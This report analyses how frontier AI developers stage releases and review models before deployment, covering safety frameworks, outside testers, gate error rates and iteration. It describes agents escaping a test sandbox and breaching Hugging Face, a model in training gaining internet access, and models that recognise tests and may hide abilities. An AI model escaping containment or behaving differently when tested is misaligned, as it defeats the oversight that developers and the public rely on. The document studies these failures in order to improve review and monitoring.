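# Structuring staged release and pre-release review of frontier AI systems

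## From finished model to general use

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model near the limit of what such models can do at the time. The same model can write text and software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. The category has no exact boundary. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists several marks of a frontier model, such as a clear advance on the state of the art, a new scale of computing or the ability to act in the world, but a model needs only some of them to qualify.

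Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build frontier AI models. After training a model and before making it available to any customer, the company tests it, lets its own staff work with it, gives it to outside testers and often opens it to a few chosen organisations. These steps overlap, and a company may repeat or skip one.

### The model and the product around it

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Customers rarely use the model on its own. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), tools such as web search or a command line, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring that looks for misuse or for actions nobody authorised. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards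 are part of the weights, because training has taught the model to refuse certain requests, while others, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, are separate from the weights.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as separate products, but they have identical weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it said that questions on some topics would go to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that its cautious settings would sometimes catch harmless requests.

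A test result applies to the particular combination of model and product setup that was tested. OpenAI noted under its published scores for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its system prompt and tools differ from those used in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals, for the main model without the classifiers that protect the product. That is a sensible way to measure one layer of protection, but it doesn't show how well the layers work together.

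A company can also correct a problem much faster by rewriting a system prompt or retuning a filter than by changing the model's weights, which requires more training and another round of tests.

### Training and saved versions

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the company shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. During training, the company saves copies of the model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it built in early 2026, also describes a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which Anthropic used for some tests of dangerous abilities.

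At this point the company can still change the data, train further or go back to an earlier snapshot, and the decision to halt is normally its own. OpenAI decided to halt some training in the summer of 2026, after AI agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for longer while it tightened the security of its training systems. It restarted the large run on 28 August, six days before Astra's launch. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so a "finished" model is just the snapshot the company has decided to release while it works on the next one.

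### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, usually before anyone outside has it. Staff give the model real work, often with access to the company's code and computers, so it can do damage well before public release.

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic treated internal release as a serious step. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it could harm internal infrastructure. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours before wide internal use to review the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. An early version passed the review, and staff got access to it on 24 February 2026.

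OpenAI went further with Astra. It made alignment tests a condition of internal use and began with a period of restricted access. It encrypted the saved checkpoints and monitored every internal use of the model that involved tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work. It also paused jobs that did not yet meet the new rules. OpenAI later built its monitoring for customers on this internal system, so internal use tested the safeguards as well as the model.

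In both checks, the companies' own staff wrote the tests and judged the results. The companies could still retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off without a customer noticing.

### Company tests and the decision to release

An evaluation is a fixed, scored test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model as an adversary would, looking for ways to make it fail. Anthropic combines automated evaluations and expert red-teaming with uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance at a task. It tests several snapshots of the model, partly to see the trend. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the findings change its assessment of risk.

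Such decisions usually rest on a safety framework, which is a set of published rules. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes these frameworks as connecting test results to decisions about development and deployment. The framework's influence on the decision varies. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its protections. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but the company still withheld the model from general sale, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its framework had not required it to withhold the model.

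The later a company finds a problem, the less it can do to fix it. OpenAI used its delay in part to train Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic handled weaknesses in some areas of child safety in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 largely by editing the claude.ai system prompt, and left the fix in training to future models. Such an edit is quick, but it doesn't change the model for customers who use it outside claude.ai.

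The developer reports most of this in a system card, a long document about the model's training, test results and safeguards that normally appears on launch day. The developer can revise the card afterwards, as OpenAI did several times with Astra's in September 2026, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

### The outside testers

Three organisations recur in these documents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the models' underlying capabilities.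 In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the parties have since renegotiated them.

The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests models before and after launch. It studies topics including cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and whether people can keep control of a model that does not behave as intended.

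METR is a research group outside government that studies how much a model can do on its own and how far AI speeds up AI research. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. It has also assessed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

None of the three can veto a release under these arrangements. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its risk assessment and launch decision, and NIST refers to voluntary product improvements. If a tester reports a worrying result, the company can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or go ahead with it.

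Test results also depend on which version of a model testers receive. The UK institute, METR and a third group, Frontier Design, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testing a more capable version errs on the safe side when the test is for dangerous abilities. It would be less reassuring in a test of behaviour, which later training could improve or worsen. A deeper problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear before release, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

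### From a few users to everyone

A stage is a level of access that sets who may use the model, which of its abilities they may use, and which safeguards apply. In a limited preview, only selected outside organisations may use the model, while at general availability any customer may.

Previews vary widely in their terms and length. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software, allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work, and planned no general release of that model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. Its most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. During a preview, the company knows who its users are and can still narrow access, retune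 filters or call off the wider launch, but a preview of a few days leaves little time to retrain anything.

At general availability, many customers reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on servers run by the company or a cloud provider. Because the weights stay on those servers, the company can keep changing the product. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. Customers who build on a model don't always welcome changes. OpenAI offers snapshots on its *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers so that they can stay with one fixed version.

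The company can also perform a rollback, withdrawing a released version and returning to an earlier one. A government may also force it to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI and its voluntary tests. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and in September it released the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

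Some developers go further and publish a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Users can run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer may publish a better version, but neither it nor a government has a practical way to recall the copies. Outside testers still examine open-weight models. The AI Security Institute and CAISI, for example, jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3. The institute also found that two other recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

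### How strict, and in how many stages?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that could break into well-protected systems. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of partners, while OpenAI spent several weeks on safeguards and then planned to take Astra from its first outside users to general sale within days. Each company was choosing how many stages to have and how strict to make its reviews. A review is a point at which someone judges the evidence about a model before work or access may go on. In a strict review, the model must meet every criterion fixed beforehand before it can proceed, whereas a loose review is closer to a status report.

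How strict should the reviews of a frontier model be, and how many stages should its release have? Makers of cars, machines and ordinary software face a similar choice, which research on product engineering has tied to two factors, integration difficulty and technical risk. Integration difficulty is how costly and slow it is to assemble the whole system and test it under realistic conditions. Technical risk is uncertainty about whether the system will perform as specified. Should these two factors also determine the strictness of reviews and the number of release stages for a frontier model?

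## Pre-release reviews and what makes them rigid

A review, or gate, has six parts. The trigger is the event that makes the review necessary, such as a plan to release a new model. The evidence is what the reviewers look at, such as test scores and red-teaming reports, and the criterion is the standard the evidence must meet. The decider is the person or group that makes the decision. The possible outcomes are usually approval, refusal, or a request for more tests or narrower access. The last part is any power to override the result, either by overruling the decider or rewriting the rules.

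A weakness in one part of a review process can make the other parts ineffective. Demanding tests achieve little if the chief executive can release a model that failed them, and a strict criterion achieves little if most updates never trigger a review.

### Rigidity and frequency

*Comparing Product Development Processes and Managing Risk* (Unger and Eppinger, 2009) uses case studies of ten companies to compare how firms develop products, and rates reviews from 1 to 5 on rigidity and frequency. Rigidity is how strictly a review holds a project to criteria that the company fixed beforehand. Despite the scales' names, high scores mean flexible or infrequent reviews, so the strictest possible review scores 1 for rigidity.

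Suppose an AI company has decided in advance that a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and the model refuses 91%. If the review requires a strict pass, the company holds the model back until it reaches 95%. If the review allows a conditional pass, the company can release the model on stated terms, perhaps to 50 vetted customers while engineers spend two weeks improving the filter. If the review is only a status report, the team presents the 91% figure and the company launches the model as planned.

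A conditional pass works only if someone checks the condition later and can withdraw access if it isn't met. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a conditional pass for an open-weight release is effectively unconditional.

The rigidity of a review is separate from the strictness of its standard. If a company required every model to meet a refusal rate of 50%, without exception, its review would be perfectly rigid but nearly useless. Vague criteria are a different problem. If a model must pose "acceptable" risk and nobody has defined "acceptable", the reviewers set the standard when they make the decision, however firmly they then apply it.

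Review frequency also varies independently. A company that reviews every saved checkpoint can catch problems while it still has time to retrain, but each review takes staff time and computing power. Many companies would presumably make frequent reviews light and save strict reviews for a few important steps.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier AI companies set out their most important reviews in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose frameworks all cover accountability and how the company will update the framework, so companies normally keep the power to rewrite their own rules.

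The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new route to such harm. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act.

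Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked capability levels" for significant ones. It covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres instead on risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are and how well it has contained the danger. Outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

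| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, including powerful agents for internal use only | Recurring risk reports, plus a review before internal deployment | The first external deployment of a new frontier model; later versions only after a substantial change |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints | External reviewers of risk reports, subject to the trust's approval | Internal and external experts, as needed |
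| Who decides | The CEO or the CEO's delegate; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Company executives, with sign-off points for the board and the trust | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What a failed review forces | At High, no deployment until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, a halt in development until OpenAI has specified a standard for safeguards | No halt in development if a rival has already released a comparable or better model | No external deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable; the same for high-risk internal use at the levels for AI research and misalignment |
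| What the company can waive or rewrite | It can lower required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones; leadership approves changes to the framework | It can revise the policy, and went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months | It can skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as to a few trusted testers; it can revise the framework |

OpenAI's written process is the most detailed. It starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, if it wants more evidence. For a model over the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could happen, what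 would prevent it and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. The CEO makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so the group can't block a decision by delaying.

The process is rigid at the start and becomes looser towards the end. OpenAI sets the test score thresholds beforehand, but the final decision depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. That seems a little harsh, since the rule does forbid some releases. But two honest reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the model had passed.

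Google DeepMind leaves still more to judgement. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it may not choose specific protections until a model has reached a dangerous level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin, with limited outside accountability. The phrase "appropriate governance function" doesn't specify whether a safety committee, a product executive or someone else decides.

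Anthropic moved furthest from rigid gates. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it said it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. thezvi regards the change as a broken promise that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI argues that, on balance, it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. A company that drops a rigid rule under pressure misleads everyone who planned around it, but if the rule is flexible, outsiders have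 little idea of when the company would stop.

All three companies let a rival's behaviour affect the standard. OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind treats weaker protections on other public models as one consideration among several. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a capability that everyone already has prevents little harm. These provisions also mean no company has completely fixed its criterion beforehand.

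### Changing the criteria during a review

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In those few weeks, with the model already in existence, OpenAI wrote new security requirements and assessed its own work against them. OpenAI reported that it paused some training but continued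 smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

The halt was still a review, because it held up training and release while people judged evidence. But it was less rigid than the word "halt" suggests, because OpenAI was writing the standard while waiting to launch the model. In OpenAI's defence, a good standard would have been hard to write for a kind of model that nobody had yet seen, and the new requirements were stricter than the old ones.

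A late change can be judged by what the old criterion would have decided. If the model would have failed the old rule but passes the new one, the company has overridden its gate, whatever it calls the change. Astra is hard to classify as either an override or a tightening because the old rule didn't specify a standard. Someone had to set one, and the choice would have been more convincing if that person had no stake in the launch date.

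Google DeepMind's ordinary procedure has a version of this problem. The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, their response may include changing the threshold. This is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious. But a company could also change a threshold to explain away a real warning, so the written reasons for the change matter a great deal.

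### Small updates

Companies update models much more often than they launch new ones, and a full review of every update would be very expensive. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company may not know about an unexpected increase until it has tested for one. A broader rule requires review of any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risk. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply.

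Google DeepMind handles this more carefully. After a round of post-training, it runs a lighter check for material changes in capability. It requires a new full assessment only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable.

The check compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small updates can't add up to a large change without being noticed. For example, if five updates each raise a model's score on a dangerous task by 4%, together they raise it by about 22%. Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss the larger increase.

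A company can also make a model more dangerous without changing its abilities, for example by letting customers retrain it or by loosening a filter. OpenAI's rules explicitly cover significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Google DeepMind's test for new versions is based on capability, but material changes to a safety case go back for review. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one only for models at a critical level, so below that level a weaker filter might not trigger a new review.

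### How often a gate makes mistakes

Even a rigid review will pass some dangerous models and block some safe ones. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. The company would then release 20 dangerous models and block 90 safe ones.

The gate stops 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%. Of the 170 that the gate stops, 90 are safe, or about 53%.

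In general, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and *f* the share of safe models that they wrongly stop. Then:

- dangerous share of passed models = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]
- mistaken share of stops = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]

A gate can be worth having even if more than half of the models it stops are safe to release. In this example, it prevents 80 dangerous releases and causes 90 needless delays, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release does, on average, more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless delay. A delay of a few weeks is expensive for an AI company, but that loss is tiny compared with severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

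The company could respond to these errors in several ways:

| Gate | Dangerous models among those passed | Safe models among those stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 90 of 170 (53%) |
| Stricter: catches 90%, wrongly stops 20% | 10 of 730 (1.4%) | 180 of 270 (67%) |
| Original, with a second test for models that pass | 4 of 733 (0.5%) | 171 of 267 (64%) |
| Original, with a second test for models that fail | 36 of 927 (3.9%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |

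The last row is the most worrying because a company with a launch date has an obvious reason to retest a model that failed, and much less reason to retest one that passed. Retesting only the failures removes most of the mistaken stops, which everyone will notice and welcome. It also nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through, from 20 to 36, which nobody will notice until later. This applies to retesting an unchanged model. If the company has actually fixed the problem, a new test is justified.

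The second test in the table is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The errors of real tests are unlikely to be that independent. If a model hides an ability because it recognises that it is being tested, a similar test will probably miss it too. A second test helps more when it uses a different method, such as watching the model do real work.

The results also depend heavily on how many models are dangerous. If the share is 1%, the same tests produce stops that are mistaken about 93% of the time. Staff who see repeated false alarms may stop taking the gate seriously.

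The same numbers help interpret the record of a gate that has never stopped a model. The original gate stops 17% of models, so by chance it would pass ten in a row about 16% of the time, but 20 in a row only about 2% of the time. Ten straight passes are therefore weak evidence that a gate is a formality. Twenty are fairly strong evidence that it is easier to pass than its owner claims, or that dangerous models are rarer than assumed. A developer that knows the criteria may also fix its models before the formal review, in which case the gate is working.

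By late 2026, developers had begun to report holding back models on safety grounds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

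Such decisions are evidence of caution, but they don't necessarily show that a gate works. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general sale when its framework did not require it to. Cases where leaders chose to wait can't show whether a gate would stop a model they wanted to release, which is the harder test.

### When a review before release comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models under test included one that OpenAI had not released, but Astra was not involved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

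A review just before release, however strict, could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during a test, and companies run tests to collect the evidence for such a review. A model that its developer never plans to release might never undergo one.

The safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would probably have prevented the breach. After testing them retrospectively, OpenAI concluded that they would have. In a later simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests without those safeguards. Astra made no such attempts. Astra's result is encouraging, but good behaviour in a simulation of a past incident doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation.

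The framework had a gap in the same place. It required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability, but a test run is not clearly a deployment. It required safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

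After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

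OpenAI also made lasting changes. It strengthened the isolation of research systems from the internet and from each other, removed some shared services and standing access rights, and began testing the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. Its expanded monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

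The 30-minute rule is a small but rigid review. It has a clear trigger and a deadline, and the work stops if the evidence is still unclear by then. Most release reviews allow much more time to argue about what the evidence means.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a fairly easy test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. But an alert that early would have left a long time to stop the agents, which suggests that the lack of an alert mattered more than the speed of the response.

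On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its large training run, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Containment had failed again despite weeks of extra security work, but this time people found out quickly. A company that relied only on its review of the sandbox would have wrongly judged it secure both times.

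OpenAI also drafted rules for the training stage. In September it proposed that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that would block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. The company called safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November it said it had introduced safety cases. It now divides its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. Frontier training takes place without live internet access because the company can't yet rely on the model's alignment.

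Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, as it did with Mythos Preview, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the process. At Google DeepMind, whether a review must come before internal use depends on the type of danger. Its framework requires the company to accept the remaining risk before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached the levels for AI research or misalignment. For hacking, which the framework classes as misuse by people, it requires this only before external deployment. Neither rule requires such a review before further development, though Google DeepMind applies some protections during training. A test run like the one in July could therefore take place before either review was due.

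A model could easily be ready for one step and not for the next, because the review before each step covers different questions. Before a test, the company needs to know whether the sandbox would hold if the model tried to leave it. Before staff use the model, the company needs to know whether it can trust the model with its code and computers. Before release, it also has to consider customers who will spend weeks trying to defeat the safeguards.

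Besides causing delay, earlier reviews are less conclusive. The company knows less about a model halfway through training than about a finished one, and the model may gain dangerous abilities a week after it passes. An early pass is therefore valid only for the version and setting reviewed, and the company has to repeat the review as the model changes.

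## Iteration and what each round can change

A review can stop a model but can't improve it, so after a failed review the company has to change an earlier decision, perhaps about the training or the filters, and then try again. An iteration is a round in which the company uses what it has learned to revise an earlier decision, so running the same test twice on an unchanged model doesn't count.

Unger and Eppinger describe iteration with three measures: breadth, number and planning. They devised these measures for manufacturers and software companies, but the same measures apply fairly easily to AI.

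Breadth is how many phases of the work a round covers. For an AI model, the phases are roughly pretraining, post-training, setting up the product around the model, testing, and use. An engineer who adjusts post-training until a maths score improves stays within one phase, so the round is narrow. A broad round crosses phases. For example, customer complaints might lead a company to change its pretraining data.

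The number of iterations counts only the rounds that cross phases, which seems sensible because narrow rounds happen too often to list. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. Each of those tests was a narrow round, and the update as a whole was a broad round if OpenAI based it on how people had used the previous version.

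An iteration can be unplanned, anticipated or scheduled. Nobody expects an unplanned iteration. A company anticipates an iteration if it expects to go back and change something but doesn't know when or what. For example, OpenAI launched Astra expecting to adjust safeguards that obstructed legitimate work. A scheduled iteration has assigned dates and people. A company might run a preview for four weeks and reserve the next eight for retraining the model on what it finds.

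### Iteration and rework

Rework happens when a failure forces a company to return to earlier work. From outside it can look like iteration, since engineers repeat work in both cases. *Planning Design Iterations* (Unger and Eppinger, 2002) explains the difference with a children's game in which one player guesses a number from 1 to 100 and hears only "higher" or "lower". The first guess is nearly always wrong, but a guess of 50 removes half the possibilities, and seven well-chosen guesses are always enough. Even the wrong guesses help, because the player chose them for what they would reveal. Unger and Eppinger argue that well-managed iteration can prevent rework in the same way, by finding faults while they are still cheap to fix.

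An AI company is iterating if it finds a fault during a preview and has staff and computing power ready to retrain the model. Pulling people off other projects to deal with the same fault after general release is rework. The engineers may learn just as much from rework, but the public will already have been exposed to the fault.

The number of updates alone is weak evidence of how a company works. Five updates in a year could be five planned rounds of improvement or one release followed by four repairs. It matters more whether the company had set aside time for revisions before it knew anything was wrong.

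### What can change, and how fast

Some parts of an AI product take hours to change and others take months. The times below come from OpenAI's releases in 2025 and 2026, and other companies' times may differ.

| What changes | Rough time | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | ChatGPT's instructions, 27 April 2025 | Weaker effect than retraining |
| Version in use (rollback) | About a day after the decision | GPT-4o, 28–29 April 2025 | The earlier version may have faults of its own |
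| Filters, routing and other software around the model | Weeks for something new, less for retuning | Sending sensitive conversations to another model, autumn 2025 | Works only when the software recognises the situation |
| Post-training | About two months | ChatGPT's default model, 15 August to 3 October 2025 | Can alter other behaviour, so the model needs new tests |
| Base model, including pretraining data | Several months | GPT-6 Astra, 19 weeks after GPT-5.5 | Lessons must arrive before training starts |

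A new system prompt is the quickest change but among the weakest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it affects a model's output less than post-training does.

Changes to the software around the model can achieve more. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), even if the user had picked a different model. It had begun doing so by 27 October, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In 2026 it also began giving models short summaries of safety-relevant context. OpenAI measured a 52% improvement in safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant in cases involving harm to others, and 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm.

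In a well-documented round of post-training in autumn 2025, OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. It defined the possible harms, measured how often they occurred, checked its definitions with outside clinicians, retrained the model, and measured again. It compared the 15 August version with the one it launched on 3 October, seven weeks later. The whole effort took longer, because clinicians had been contributing for several months.

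The measured improvement depended on who judged the responses and what the new model was compared with. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the new model. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standard in such conversations became 65% less common in real traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. All three measures showed improvement, but a company that relied on the automated test alone would probably think it had nearly solved the problem.

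A company can change a model's pretraining data only by training a new base model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of its pretraining data to how its answers were graded in reinforcement learning. Astra came out on 3 September 2026, 19 weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which is dated 23 April. That interval is only a rough guide to how long such changes take, because OpenAI works on several models at once.

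A company can also withdraw a model without replacing it, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 under a government order. None of this works for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

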